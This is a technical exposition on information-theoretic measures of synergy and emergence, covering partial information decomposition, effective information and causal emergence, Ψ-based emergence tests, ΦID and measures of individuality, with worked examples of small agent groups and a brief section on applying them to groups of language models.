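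The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues already applies to two sources, and it assumes the target chain rule instead of independent identity. Under this rule, the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other part given the first. In the matching example, where M records whether two independent coin flips match, one such target consists of A's move and M.

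If we start with A's move, the total redundancy is 0 bits, because B carries no information about A's move and, once that move is known, A provides no further information about M. If we start with M, the total is 1 bit. Neither agent alone carries any information about M, but once M is known, either agent's move determines A's move. The redundancy of the same target therefore depends on which part comes first.

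Liardi and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the target chain rule contradicts Williams and Beer's original axioms. This matters in practice for groups because their joint next state is a target with many parts. If an investigator decomposes the information about one agent's next move, and then the information about a second agent's next move given the first agent's, the answer can depend on the order of the agents.

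Gutknecht found a similar problem with conditioning on a source. In his example with the hidden bit T, suppose the investigator also observes the coin C and wants the redundancy between A and B about T, given C. One method is to fix C and recompute. If C is low, A copies T and B always plays low, and if C is high, B copies T and A always plays high. In both cases one agent provides no information about T, so the redundancy is zero. The other method is to decompose all three sources together and discard whatever C provides. C is independent of T, so nothing is discarded, and the redundancy of at least 0.123 bits between A and B remains. Gutknecht proves that the two methods always agree only if a source chain rule holds, and that with three or more sources this rule is incompatible with non-negative atoms. Anyone removing the effect of a common signal, such as the feedback in the guessing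 game, has to choose between the two methods.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the problem lies in the lattice itself. They construct two systems in which the target consists of three bits, each available from one source alone or from the other two together. Both systems therefore seem to have the same three atoms of 1 bit. But in one system the target bits are independent, so the sources carry 3 bits about the target, while in the other the third bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, so the sources carry only 2. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no choice of axioms can make the lattice work. That conclusion is too strong, because their argument counts each target bit in full as an atom, whatever its relation to the others. The atoms from I_min always add up to the total, so they differ between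 the two systems, though I_min achieves this by violating independent identity.

### Which property to give up

One reply to these theorems is to drop a property. Many measures, including I_min and that of Bertschinger and co-authors, give up the target chain rule. Matthias and colleagues consider re-encoding invariance the hardest property to give up, since uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Liardi and colleagues are more open to relaxing it, and cite Daniel Chicharro's argument that the meaning of the target's components can matter. This argument has some force for agents. In a record of A's next move and B's next move, each half belongs to a particular agent, and treating the record as a single symbol with four values loses that information.

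Allowing negative atoms changes even the exclusive-or case. The shared-exclusions measure bases redundancy on what two observers both know. Suppose A and B both play low, and one observer sees A's move while the other sees B's. Both know that at least one agent played low. That leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which is a match, so the probability of a match falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Each agent's move alone carries 0 bits, so each must have +0.585 bits of unique information, which leaves only 0.415 bits of the original 1 bit as synergy. The negative redundancy can be coherently interpreted as misinformation, but anyone reporting the synergy should explain why the standard example of pure synergy scores less than half a bit.

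Allowing negative atoms is not enough to keep the target chain rule, either. Matthias and colleagues show that, if the order of the target's parts doesn't matter, the rule still conflicts with two modest requirements: a source with no information about the target has no redundancy with another source, and two sources that each determine the target are fully redundant.

Artemy Kolchinsky takes a more radical option and drops the equations, so the atoms no longer have to add up to the total. Matthias and colleagues object that if R and U₁ do not add up to I(X₁;Y), at least one of them is misnamed. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, stop using the lattice and define only unique information and synergy for larger groups. To find agent i's unique information, they replace its move with a random one that has the same relation to the target but is otherwise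 independent of the other agents' moves. They then measure how much the replacement adds to the others' information about the target. This avoids the contradictions but does not divide the total into parts.

The other reply is that different questions call for different measures. Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to begin with what they expect of independent sources. A researcher who wants two independent agents to have no synergy about a record of their moves can use the measure of Bertschinger and co-authors, which also keeps the atoms non-negative. I_min and minimum mutual information are unsuitable for that purpose. With three or more agents, the researcher has to accept negative atoms or give up re-encoding invariance. Short, noisy records also call for a continuous measure, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities produce only small errors in the atoms. All three measures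 are continuous.

An investigator should choose the measure in advance, along with the parts and the lag. For two sources, one check for synergy does not depend on that choice. If I(X₁,X₂;Y) is greater than I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y), every measure with non-negative atoms gives positive synergy. For exclusive-or, the joint information exceeds the sum by one bit. For Gutknecht's two agents, it is 0.123 bits less than the sum, so any synergy reported for them depends on the redundancy function as much as on the data.

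## Comparing causal power at two levels with effective information

Hoel's theory of causal emergence compares a detailed description of the whole group with a coarse one to determine which has the stronger causal relationships, whereas synergy concerns how the group's parts combine. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) presented the first version of the theory.

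### Effective information

Take two agents that each play low or high. If both play high, they both play high again. From any of the other three combinations, they move to one of those three at random. Call the three combinations with at least one low move states 1, 2 and 3, and call "both high" state 4. The theory uses interventions instead of a record of what the group happens to do:

1. Set the group to each of its states equally often, and record the next state each time.
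2. Compute the mutual information between the state that was set and the next state. This is the effective information, or EI.
3. Merge some states into macro states, and average over the members of each to get the macro transition probabilities.
4. Set each macro state equally often, and compute EI again.

If the macro value is higher, the system shows causal emergence, and the difference is its amount. For n states, with p_ij the probability of moving from state i to state j,

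EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p_ij log₂[ n p_ij / Σₖ p_kj ].

When all four states are set equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state was set leaves log₂3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty for states 1, 2 and 3 and none for state 4, or 1.189 bits on average. The micro EI is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. At the macro level, states 1, 2 and 3 are merged into a state A ("at least one low"), and state 4 becomes B. Each macro state always leads to itself, so the macro EI is 1 bit, a gain of 0.189 bits over the micro EI.

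EI splits into terms that show where a gain comes from. Writing X for the state that was set and X′ for the next one,

determinism = 1 − H(X′|X) / log₂n

degeneracy = 1 − H(X′) / log₂n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂n.

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single possible successor. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same few successors, which makes it hard to tell from an effect what caused it. In the four-state chain, determinism is 0.406 and degeneracy is zero, and 0.406 × 2 bits gives the 0.811 bits of effective information. Merging raises determinism to 1 but cuts the size term, log₂n, from 2 bits to 1. A coarse description therefore has higher effective information only if it removes enough uncertainty to make up for having fewer states.

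Splitting EI into determinism and degeneracy can distinguish systems that have the same EI. Suppose a system has eight states, where states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. The system is fully deterministic but highly degenerate, and its EI is 0.544 bits. If states 1 to 7 instead each lead to any of those seven states with equal probability, the EI is still 0.544 bits, but determinism is low and degeneracy is zero. Merging states 1 to 7 into a single state gives an EI of 1 bit in both cases.

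### Where the extra information comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the first of those eight-state systems to argue that the gain comes from normalisation. When all the micro states are set equally often, macro states that contain more micro states are set more often than the others. The macro-level calculation instead gives every macro state equal probability.

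In the four-state chain, if the four states are equally likely, A has probability 3/4 and B has probability 1/4. With these inherited probabilities, the mutual information between one macro state and the next is h(1/4) = 0.811 bits, the same as at the micro level, so the gain disappears. The inequality from the first section applies whenever the two levels share a distribution, so the macro variable cannot carry more information than the complete state.

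EI therefore can never rise when all the macro states contain equally many micro states, because giving the micro states equal probabilities then gives the macro states equal probabilities too. In an example from Hoel, eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its own block. The two blocks are an obvious macro description, but EI is 1 bit at both levels. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) treats this as a failure of EI to detect real emergence. The example also supports Aaronson's diagnosis, because the gain disappears when the probabilities match.

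Hoel replies to Aaronson in *a primer on causal emergence*, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective. An experimenter who wants to know whether a light switch controls a bulb flips the switch up and down equally often. Under Aaronson's rule, they would have to weight "up" and "down" by how many arrangements of atoms realise each position, so the strength of the causal relationship would depend on details that have nothing to do with switches. Aaronson read a longer version of this reply and stood by his objection.

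Hoel has a good argument for testing switch positions equally often. But the macro EI of 1 bit and the micro EI of 0.811 bits come from two different experiments, so they do not necessarily measure the same thing in different amounts. A reviewer of a later critique, in comments the journal published, sensibly argued that Hoel's choice is legitimate but limits the theory to questions about what a mechanism can do, rather than what a system actually does when it runs.

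### Ambiguous macro states

That critique, from Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022), concerns the averaging in step 3. Setting a macro state means setting one of its members, and the members can have different effects. Total cholesterol is a standard example, because raising it through LDL affects the heart differently from raising it through HDL.

The problem appears if state 3 of the four-state chain moves to any of the four states with equal probability and the other states behave as before. The micro EI is then 0.693 bits and the macro EI is 0.788 bits, which still counts as emergence under the theory. In the macro table, setting the group to A leads to B with probability one in twelve. But the true probability is one in four if the experimenter uses state 3, and zero with state 1 or 2. The macro table gives the correct effect of an intervention on A only if the experimenter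 picks among its members at random.

Eberhardt and Lee's other objection is that coarse-graining and running the system forward do not commute, so the result can depend on which is done first. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 repeats. Merge states 1 and 2 into A. If states 1 and 2 are weighted equally, A leads to state 3 half the time and stays in A otherwise, so the macro model starting from A reaches state 3 within two steps with probability 3/4. If we instead run the micro model for two steps from state 1 or 2 and then merge, the probability is 1. Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the averaging and to an equal-probability distribution that comes from outside the system.

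In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) questions what a gain in EI would mean even if the mathematics were beyond dispute. He points out that any intervention on a macro state is also an intervention on the micro states that realise it, so there is no separate macro process that could have extra causal power. EI does show when a coarse description makes interventions more predictable. Dewhurst considers that valuable, but he calls the emergence epistemic because only the description has changed.

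### Other measures of causation

One answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that the effect also appears with measures other than EI. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) found that each of a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields gave higher values at the macro level in some systems. EI was the most conservative of them. They explain the agreement by showing that the measures combine what they call causal primitives, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. Determinism and degeneracy generalise these two primitives.

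Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is the probability of the effect given the cause, minus its probability given the other possible causes. In the original four-state chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3. If the group starts in one of the other three states, it reaches state 2 with probability 2/9, so the transition from state 1 to state 2 scores 1/9. The transition from state 4 to itself scores 1. Averaged over all transitions, the micro value is 0.33. Both macro transitions score 1, whether A has probability 1/2 or 3/4.

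Despite Aaronson's objection, the macro description still scores higher than the micro description on at least one measure. The micro score is low because the micro description distinguishes the three low combinations, and nothing in the system determines which of them comes next. The macro description does not distinguish them. This fits Dewhurst's interpretation well, and Comolatti and Hoel leave open whether a higher score means more causal work, more information or a better explanation.

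### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel's second version drops the size term. Each level now gets a score for its causal primitives,

CP = determinism − degeneracy,

which runs from 0 to 1. (A variant uses sufficiency + necessity − 1.) Hoel also stops looking for a single best level. He follows a path from the micro level upward, merging states step by step, and credits each level with its gain in CP over the level before. The sum of the gains is the amount of causal emergence. For the two blocks of four states, CP rises from 0.33 to 1, so the new version detects the emergence that EI missed.

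For the four-state chain, one path merges states 1 and 2, then adds state 3. The table also shows the results of using the probabilities inherited from the micro level.

| Level | EI (bits) | Information with inherited probabilities (bits) | CP | CP with inherited probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| States 1 and 2 merged | 0.918 | 0.811 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
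| States 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 0.811 | 1 | 0.811 |

Hoel argues that the new version does not need equal probabilities to detect emergence, and the last column supports him. But the information is 0.811 bits at every level, and CP rises only because it divides this amount by log₂n, which falls from 2 to 1.585 to 1. CP measures how much of a description's capacity the system's dynamics use. A macro description can score higher without carrying any more information about the future, so the new version avoids Aaronson's objection but does not refute his underlying point.

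The path also gives a measure of how widely causal contributions are spread across levels. Hoel calls it emergent complexity and defines it as the entropy of the gains, each taken as a share of the total:

EC = −Σ pᵢ log₂pᵢ.

In the four-state chain the gains are 0.174 and 0.421, or 29% and 71% of the total, so emergent complexity (EC) is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. Hoel compared two eight-state systems that both reduce to two macro states. In one, the members of each macro state were interchangeable, most of the gain came at the last step, and EC was 1.67 bits. In the other, one member of each macro state behaved differently from the rest, so intermediate levels contributed more, and EC was 2.07 bits.

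A single path includes only an arbitrary selection of the possible descriptions, so Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, credit each level with its gain over the best level below it on any path. Eight states can already be merged in 4,140 ways, and the largest systems they analysed, which had 40 states, were searched by sampling paths. They also designed systems in which only one macro level contributes. The states in these systems form rings, and at each step the system either stays in its current state or moves to the next one in the ring, so merging states simplifies the dynamics only when the whole ring is merged.

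Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. For the ambiguity criticism, this depends on a consistency check in Hoel's 2025 paper. The check starts the system in every state and discards any macro level whose model doesn't track the system exactly over the next five steps. It would reject the modified chain, where state 3 behaves differently from states 1 and 2, and the countdown from state 1 to state 3, so it is a substantive response to Eberhardt and Lee. But Jansma and Hoel dropped the check, reporting without data that it made no significant difference to their results. Investigators who use their method should restore the check.

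### Learning a coarse-graining

All of this assumes a known transition table. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, try to learn both the dynamics and the coarse-graining from recordings. In their system, NIS+, an invertible neural network compresses the micro state into a few macro variables, and a second network predicts the next values of those variables. Running the first network in reverse turns the prediction back into a micro state. Training maximises the EI of the macro dynamics, subject to a limit on the error in predicting the micro state. Without that limit, the system could learn a macro variable that is perfectly predictable but useless. Yang and colleagues also intend the limit to prevent the problems that Eberhardt and Lee identified, because grouping states with very different futures into one macro state causes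 prediction errors. They give more weight to macro states that are rare in the data, to imitate equal-probability interventions.

They tested NIS+ on simulated flocks, cellular automata and an epidemic model, and on brain scans of 830 people watching the same film. For the epidemic, they made four micro variables by duplicating the shares of healthy and infected people and adding noise. NIS+ recovered the two-variable dynamics and predicted ten steps ahead better than the competing networks, even for a region of states missing from its training data.

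NIS+'s predictions are better evidence than its emergence score. For continuous data, it averages EI over dimensions, so a macro description that keeps the same total information in half as many variables doubles its score. This is the same effect as dividing by log₂n. Choosing the best coarse-graining is not enough to show emergence either, because, as Liu and Zhang note, the optimum may not be unique and may show no emergence.

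Researchers can also intervene on a learned model when the system itself cannot be reset. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, did this with a model fitted to air-quality records. They set the parts independently of one another, so they take redundancy to be zero and define synergy as the joint EI minus the sum of the individual EIs. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of atoms in PID but does not resolve the dispute over redundancy. If two agents choose high or low by independent coin flips and a job runs only when both choose high, their method gives 0.189 bits of synergy. I_min, minimum mutual information and the measure of Bertschinger and co-authors all give 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.311 bits of redundancy.

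### Requirements for a group of language models

Groups of language models suit this theory better than animals do, because an experimenter can restart them from any recorded state. Completing the transition table is still hard, since ten agents that each choose a number from 0 to 50 have about 10¹⁷ joint states. Sorting the guesses into low and high reduces these to 1,024, but makes "high" an ambiguous intervention. The experimenter has to enter a particular guess, and an agent may react differently to having guessed 26 than to having guessed 50.

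The guessing game allows a method that takes less work. The agents cannot see one another, so they choose independently once their histories and the feedback are fixed. An experimenter can therefore sample each agent's responses separately and calculate the group's transition probabilities from them. However, this requires a complete state for each agent, and an agent's next guess may depend on its entire conversation. Setting only the last guess means editing that conversation, which can leave the agent with a history that makes no sense, such as a search that closes in on 20 and then jumps to 47.

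Weighting all states equally also means that EI may mostly describe how agents behave in states they never reach without intervention. If ten identical agents always move together, the group visits only two of its 1,024 low/high states, and those two make up 0.2% of the interventions used to calculate its EI.

Finally, the result depends on the models' temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose their words. A higher temperature makes each agent noisier and so lowers determinism at the micro level. If the noise mostly moves the group between states within the same macro state, the measured emergence goes up even though the agents are no better coordinated. An investigator would have to fix the temperature in advance and report how the score changes with it.

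## Testing whether the whole predicts its own future

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, criticise effective information for counting states that a group never reaches. Their theory can instead weight states by how often they occur. They test whether a macro variable carries information about the group's future that no single part carries. Their practical tests need only a record of the group and a candidate macro variable, and involve two variables at a time.

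### Emergence relative to the parts

As before, X stands for the present states of all the parts and V for the macro variable. X′ and V′ are their values some steps later. V has to be supervenient, which means that X determines V, apart from any independent noise. V is causally emergent if it has unique information about X′, in the PID sense, relative to the parts taken singly:

Un⁽¹⁾(V ; X′ | X) > 0.

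This is consistent with the rule that V can never predict more than the complete state X. V only has to provide predictive information that no agent provides alone, which it can do because it combines their states. The superscript is the order of emergence. At order 2, V also has to provide information that no pair of agents provides, and higher orders extend this to larger subgroups.

Rosas and colleagues distinguish two forms, and a group can show both. In downward causation, V has unique information about the future of a particular part. In causal decoupling, V has information about its own future that no single part contains, either now or later.

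They also prove that a group has some emergent macro variable exactly when its present state has synergy about its future state. An investigator can therefore test for emergence without proposing a V, which Yuan and colleagues present as an advantage over Hoel's approach. But the proof takes the group's entire state as V, so it does not show that the group has a macro variable simpler than a full list of what everyone is doing.

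### Ψ, Δ and Γ

Computing unique information takes a lot of data and a choice of redundancy function. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer three quantities that use only ordinary mutual information. For order 1 they are

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′)

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′).

Ψ is the information that the macro variable V carries about its own future, minus the sum of the information that each part carries about V's future. Δ is the largest value of the same difference when a single part's future replaces V's. Γ is the most information that V carries about any single part's future. A positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence, a positive Δ for downward causation, and a positive Ψ with Γ equal to zero for causal decoupling.

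The main example in *Reconciling emergences* is a conserved parity. Suppose three agents each play high or low, and V is the parity of the number playing high (odd or even). Each round, the group moves at random to one of the four combinations with the same parity. If the number is odd, the next combination has either one agent playing high (three ways) or all three (one way). Each agent plays high in two of these four combinations, so its next move, taken alone, is equally likely to be high or low. The same is true if the number is even.

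One agent's present move also gives no information about the parity, because the other two moves are equally likely to make the total odd or even. Each part therefore provides 0 bits about V′, while V provides 1 bit, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Γ is zero because the parity doesn't help to predict any single agent, so the system shows causal decoupling. Even two of the three agents together give no information about the parity, so it is also emergent at order 2.

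The table adds two rules based on the other examples from Rosas and colleagues. All three groups start from a random combination of moves.

| Rule for the next round | Ψ (bits) | Δ (bits) | Γ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group moves at random but keeps its parity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays high if the number of highs was odd; the others flip separate coins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 does the same; the other two share one coin flip, so they match | 1 | 1 | 1 |

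The second row shows that emergence does not require a positive Ψ. The parity is emergent because it determines agent 1's next move, which no single agent's present move predicts. But the other agents' coin flips make the next parity random, so V does not help predict V′, and Ψ is zero.

These values also depend on the random start. From the second round on, agent 1's move in the third group always reveals the parity by itself, so Ψ and Δ both fall to zero. The first group's parity never changes in a log of a single game, so V has no entropy and Ψ is zero. An investigator would need logs of many games, or a parity that sometimes changes. If the group keeps its parity with probability 0.9, a long log gives Ψ = 0.531 bits.

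Rosas and colleagues also computed these quantities for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which small moving patterns, called particles, can collide. They aimed two particles at each other on a grid of 225 cells and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of particle were present. Its starting value had a mutual information of 0.99 with its final value, and Ψ was 0.58, so the 225 cells, taken one at a time, accounted for the other 0.41. Γ was 0.009, which they treat as a sign of causal decoupling. Strictly, the criterion requires zero, and the reported error of 0.0002 is much too small to explain the difference.

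### What a positive Ψ depends on

The proof that a positive Ψ implies synergy has three steps. First, V carries no more information about V′ than X does, so Ψ is at most I(X;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′). Second, this difference is at most the synergy that the parts have about V′. Third, the synergy about V′ is at most the synergy about X′, because V′ is computed from X′.

Rosas and colleagues list the properties that a decomposition needs for these steps, and minimum mutual information has them. The third step excludes some other measures. For example, two independent coin flips have 1 bit of synergy about whether they match. Whether they match can be computed from a record of both flips, so by the third step the flips must also have at least 1 bit of synergy about that record. The independent identity property, which the measure of Bertschinger and co-authors satisfies, requires that synergy to be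 zero. So Ψ doesn't require choosing a particular redundancy function, but it does require rejecting the independent identity property, and agents that never interact can get a positive score.

Supervenience is easy to violate by accident. Any outside variable that predicts its own future, such as a clock, has a positive Ψ if the parts carry no information about it. Rosas and colleagues faced this problem with recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain. For V, they used a prediction of the monkey's wrist position computed from the electrodes, and Ψ was positive. They could not use the actual position because the electrodes miss much of the brain activity that moves the wrist.

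In the guessing game, the group's error depends on the hidden target as well as on the guesses. Riedl's micro variables already subtract each agent's share of the target from its guess, so they determine the error. Raw guesses pooled from games with different targets would not. Current guesses also generally wouldn't determine a moving average of the error over several rounds. The same problem would arise if the error were computed from exact guesses but the parts were recorded only as "low" or "high". This binning would make the agents' guesses look less predictive of the future error than they are, which would inflate Ψ.

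Like synergy, emergence in this sense depends on the choice of parts. We can describe two agents' moves as A's move and B's move, or as A's move and whether the two match. Both descriptions contain the same information, but in the second the match is itself a part, so its conservation is no longer emergent. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, accept this dependence, because a theory about parts and wholes should give a different answer when the parts change. That is reasonable if there is an independent reason for choosing those parts, as there is for ten separate conversations.

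Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, deliberately changed the parts by merging elements of small on/off networks into larger ones. They then decomposed the information about the future at both levels. In some networks, the total information stayed the same while its balance shifted from redundancy towards synergy. Their result concerns synergy among the merged elements, whereas Ψ compares one macro variable with the original parts. They also used I_min, which assigns synergy even to independent sources when the target is their joint state.

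### Splitting the future as well as the past

PID treats the group's next state as a single target. It can show that two agents jointly carry a bit of information about the future, but not whether that bit ends up with one agent, with both, or only in the combination of their moves. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) therefore decomposes both the current state and the next one. Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, labels each piece of information by how the agents hold it now and how they hold it later. With two agents, there are four possibilities at each time (redundant, unique to A, unique to B and synergistic), which makes 16 combinations, called atoms.

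Ordinary mutual information gives nine equations for these atoms. Redundancy functions, applied from present to future and from future to present, give six more. The last equation comes from a double-redundancy function, which specifies how much information both agents hold now and both still hold later. ΦID therefore requires a choice of double-redundancy function as well as the already disputed choice of how to measure redundancy.

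Mediano and colleagues show what the finer division adds with three pairs of agents. In each pair, the present moves are independent coin flips:

| Rule for the next moves | The only non-zero atom |
|---|---|
| B copies A's last move; A flips a coin | unique to A → unique to B |
| A plays high if the last moves differed; B flips a coin | synergistic → unique to A |
| The pair moves at random but keeps its parity | synergistic → synergistic |

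In all three pairs, the joint state carries 1 bit of information about the next joint state, and neither agent's move carries any about that agent's next move. An older measure of integrated information subtracts each part's information about its own future from the total, so it gives 1 bit for all three pairs, including the first, where the score comes from simple imitation.

Transfer entropy can mislead in a similar way, because it adds up four ΦID atoms and only one of them is information moving from one part to the other. In recordings of 40 healthy people, Mediano and colleagues found more transfer entropy from breathing to heart rate than in the other direction. Most of the difference was synergy, and the pure transfer atom did not differ significantly between directions. Transfer entropy is also zero in both directions for the third pair, so it misses that pair.

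### Emergence capacity

A group's emergence capacity is the synergy that its present state has about its future state. No macro variable can have more unique information about the future than this. ΦID divides this capacity between two forms of emergence. For two agents, the part that remains synergistic in the future state is the capacity for causal decoupling, and the part that becomes redundant or unique to one agent is the capacity for downward causation.

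Computing this for ten agents is infeasible, so researchers often use pairs. Riedl and Rosas describe the procedure:

1. For each pair of agents, take their two present moves as sources and their joint next move as the target.
2. Choose a redundancy function and calculate the synergy.
3. Take the median over all pairs as the group's score.

The score doesn't require a macro variable, but like any analysis of pairs, it can miss synergy in larger groups. In the three-agent parity example, no pair's present moves help predict that pair's next moves, so every pair scores zero even though Ψ is 1 bit.

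The median pair score can hide synergy even when it occurs in pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If seven of them work together and the other three act independently, only 21 pairs lie inside the team. If the other 24 pairs score zero, the median is also zero. An investigator should therefore report the whole distribution of pair scores.

### Subtracting the same information many times

Ψ subtracts each agent's information in full, even if the agents all have the same information. When identical searchers alternate between guessing too low and too high, the sign of their error carries 1 bit about its next sign, and so does each agent's guess. With ten agents, Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9 bits. This group has no synergy about the sign, and the negative score doesn't falsely indicate any.

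Now suppose that each of ten agents makes a move and also shows a red or blue flag. All the flags have the same colour, which is random at the start of a game and never changes, and the moves keep their parity. If V consists of the colour and the parity, it carries 2 bits about V′. Each agent's flag supplies the colour, so each agent carries 1 bit about V′, and Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8 bits, even though the group still has one bit of synergy in its parity. Ψ would be zero with two agents, and each further agent lowers it by one bit.

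*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that Ψ counts a piece of information 1 − g times if g individual agents can each supply it. Synergy therefore counts once, unique information cancels out, and information that all ten agents share counts −9 times. As a result, large groups and orderly groups tend to get negative scores, and a negative Ψ is inconclusive. Higher orders make this worse. At order 2, Ψ subtracts the information each of the 45 pairs supplies, which gives −43 bits for the group with flags.

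Older measures of integrated information have the same problem. Mediano and colleagues simulated whole-brain activity while increasing the coupling between regions. The usual measure dropped below zero at the point where activity rose sharply, as if the brain were least integrated there. After they added back the doubly redundant atom, the measure peaked at that point instead.

### The lattice expansion

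Sas and colleagues correct Ψ by adding back the information that it subtracts too often, starting from the bottom of the PID lattice. They call this the lattice expansion. For n agents, the first-order formula is

Ψ_corrected = Ψ + (n − 1) R,

where R is the information about V′ that all n agents share. V contains this information once and Ψ subtracts it n times, so adding it back n − 1 times leaves a balance of zero. The group with flags now scores −8 + 9 × 1 = 1 bit, which is exactly its synergy. The identical searchers score −9 + 9 × 1 = 0. The uncorrected scores of −8 and −9 gave no hint of this difference.

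The formula needs a redundancy function. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, so R is the smallest of the amounts I(Xⱼ;V′). Calculating Ψ already requires all of these amounts, so the correction adds almost no computation. It made scores positive for an orderly simulated flock and for schools of fish.

A single exception can defeat the first-order correction. If one of the ten agents has no flag, Ψ is 2 − 9 = −7 bits. That agent carries nothing about V′, so R is zero and the score stays at −7. The second-order formula also adds back what groups of n − 1 agents share:

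Ψ_corrected = Ψ + (n − 2) Σᵢ R₋ᵢ + [n − 1 − n(n − 2)] R,

where R₋ᵢ is the information shared by everyone except agent i. The last term prevents the formula from adding back too much of what all n agents share. Here only the nine agents with flags share anything, so the score becomes −7 + 8 × 1 = 1 bit. Two agents without flags would require the third order.

Carrying the expansion to the end removes all the repeated subtraction. With minimum mutual information, the many terms then collapse to a simple expression:

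I(V;V′) − maxⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′).

The fully corrected score therefore tests only whether V predicts its own future better than the best single agent does, which is a much easier test to pass than the original Ψ. V can pass just by pooling different pieces of information from different agents. This pooled information counts as synergy under minimum mutual information, but as unique information under other redundancy functions. The correction makes the test more sensitive, but a positive result now depends on the redundancy function.

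Sas and colleagues equate the fully corrected score with the group's synergy about V′. The two are equal only if V keeps all the information that the parts contain about V′, a condition called informational closure. Otherwise, the score is a lower bound on the synergy.

### Learning the macro variable

Calculating Ψ requires a candidate V, and many groups have no obvious one. Riedl and Rosas point to recent work that uses Ψ as a training objective to learn V. A model takes the states of the parts as input and outputs V, and training adjusts the model to raise Ψ. This works because Ψ can be made differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change to the model would change the score. In the parity example, a successful search would find the parity without anyone proposing it as V.

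But the variable with the highest Ψ may not be the one that matters most to the group. In the group of ten with flags, the options compare as follows:

| Macro variable | Ψ (bits) | First-order corrected Ψ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the flags | −9 | 0 |
| Parity of the moves | 1 | 1 |
| Colour and parity together | −8 | 1 |

Training on Ψ would select the parity and discard the colour. If the colour represented the group's agreed direction of travel, the learned variable would omit the group's most obvious collective property. Training on the corrected score would remove the penalty for including the colour but would not reward including it. NIS+ is less exposed to this problem because it also has to predict the micro state.

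Errors in estimating mutual information are also more dangerous during training. If the estimates for the individual agents are too low, Ψ is too high, and the search will favour variables where this error is largest. This is another reason to score the learned V on new games, with a separate estimator for the individual agents' mutual information terms.

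## Finding where a collective agent begins and ends

Computing Ψ and the other scores requires a list of the group's members. If the list leaves out an agent that matters or includes a bystander, the result describes the wrong group. Several methods try to find the members from the data.

### Individuals as carriers of information

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They wanted a definition that doesn't depend on membranes or reproduction, because most worker ants never reproduce and a virus can copy itself only with its host's machinery. In their theory, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

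The investigator splits the recorded variables into a candidate system S and an environment E, which is everything else. If S′ is the system's next state, the chain rule divides the information about it in two ways:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′|S) = I(E;S′) + I(S;S′|E).

Three of these terms serve as measures:

- organismal individuality, A* = I(S;S′)
- colonial individuality, A = I(S;S′|E)
- environmental determination, nC = I(E;S′|S).

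In PID terms, A* is the information unique to the system plus the information it shares redundantly with the environment. Krakauer and colleagues associate it with organisms, which hold a lot of information about their environment. A is the information unique to the system plus synergy. It suits microbes that hold little information about their environment and depend on constant interaction with it. nC is synergy plus the information unique to the environment. It identifies structure that the environment imposes, such as a vortex in a heated fluid.

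Their worked example has one system and one environment, each in state −1 (low) or +1 (high). Leaving out a constant bias, the probability that the system is high next is

1 / (1 + e^(−2(αs + βe + γse))),

where s and e are the present states. The system follows its own state with strength α, the environment's with strength β, and whether the two match with strength γ. If one strength is 1.1 and the others are zero, the system follows that influence nine times in ten. This gives the following values in bits:

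| The system follows | The environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own last state | flips a coin | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| the environment's last state | flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| the environment's last state | repeats itself nine times in ten | 0.198 | 0 | 0.333 |
| whether the two last states matched | flips a coin | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

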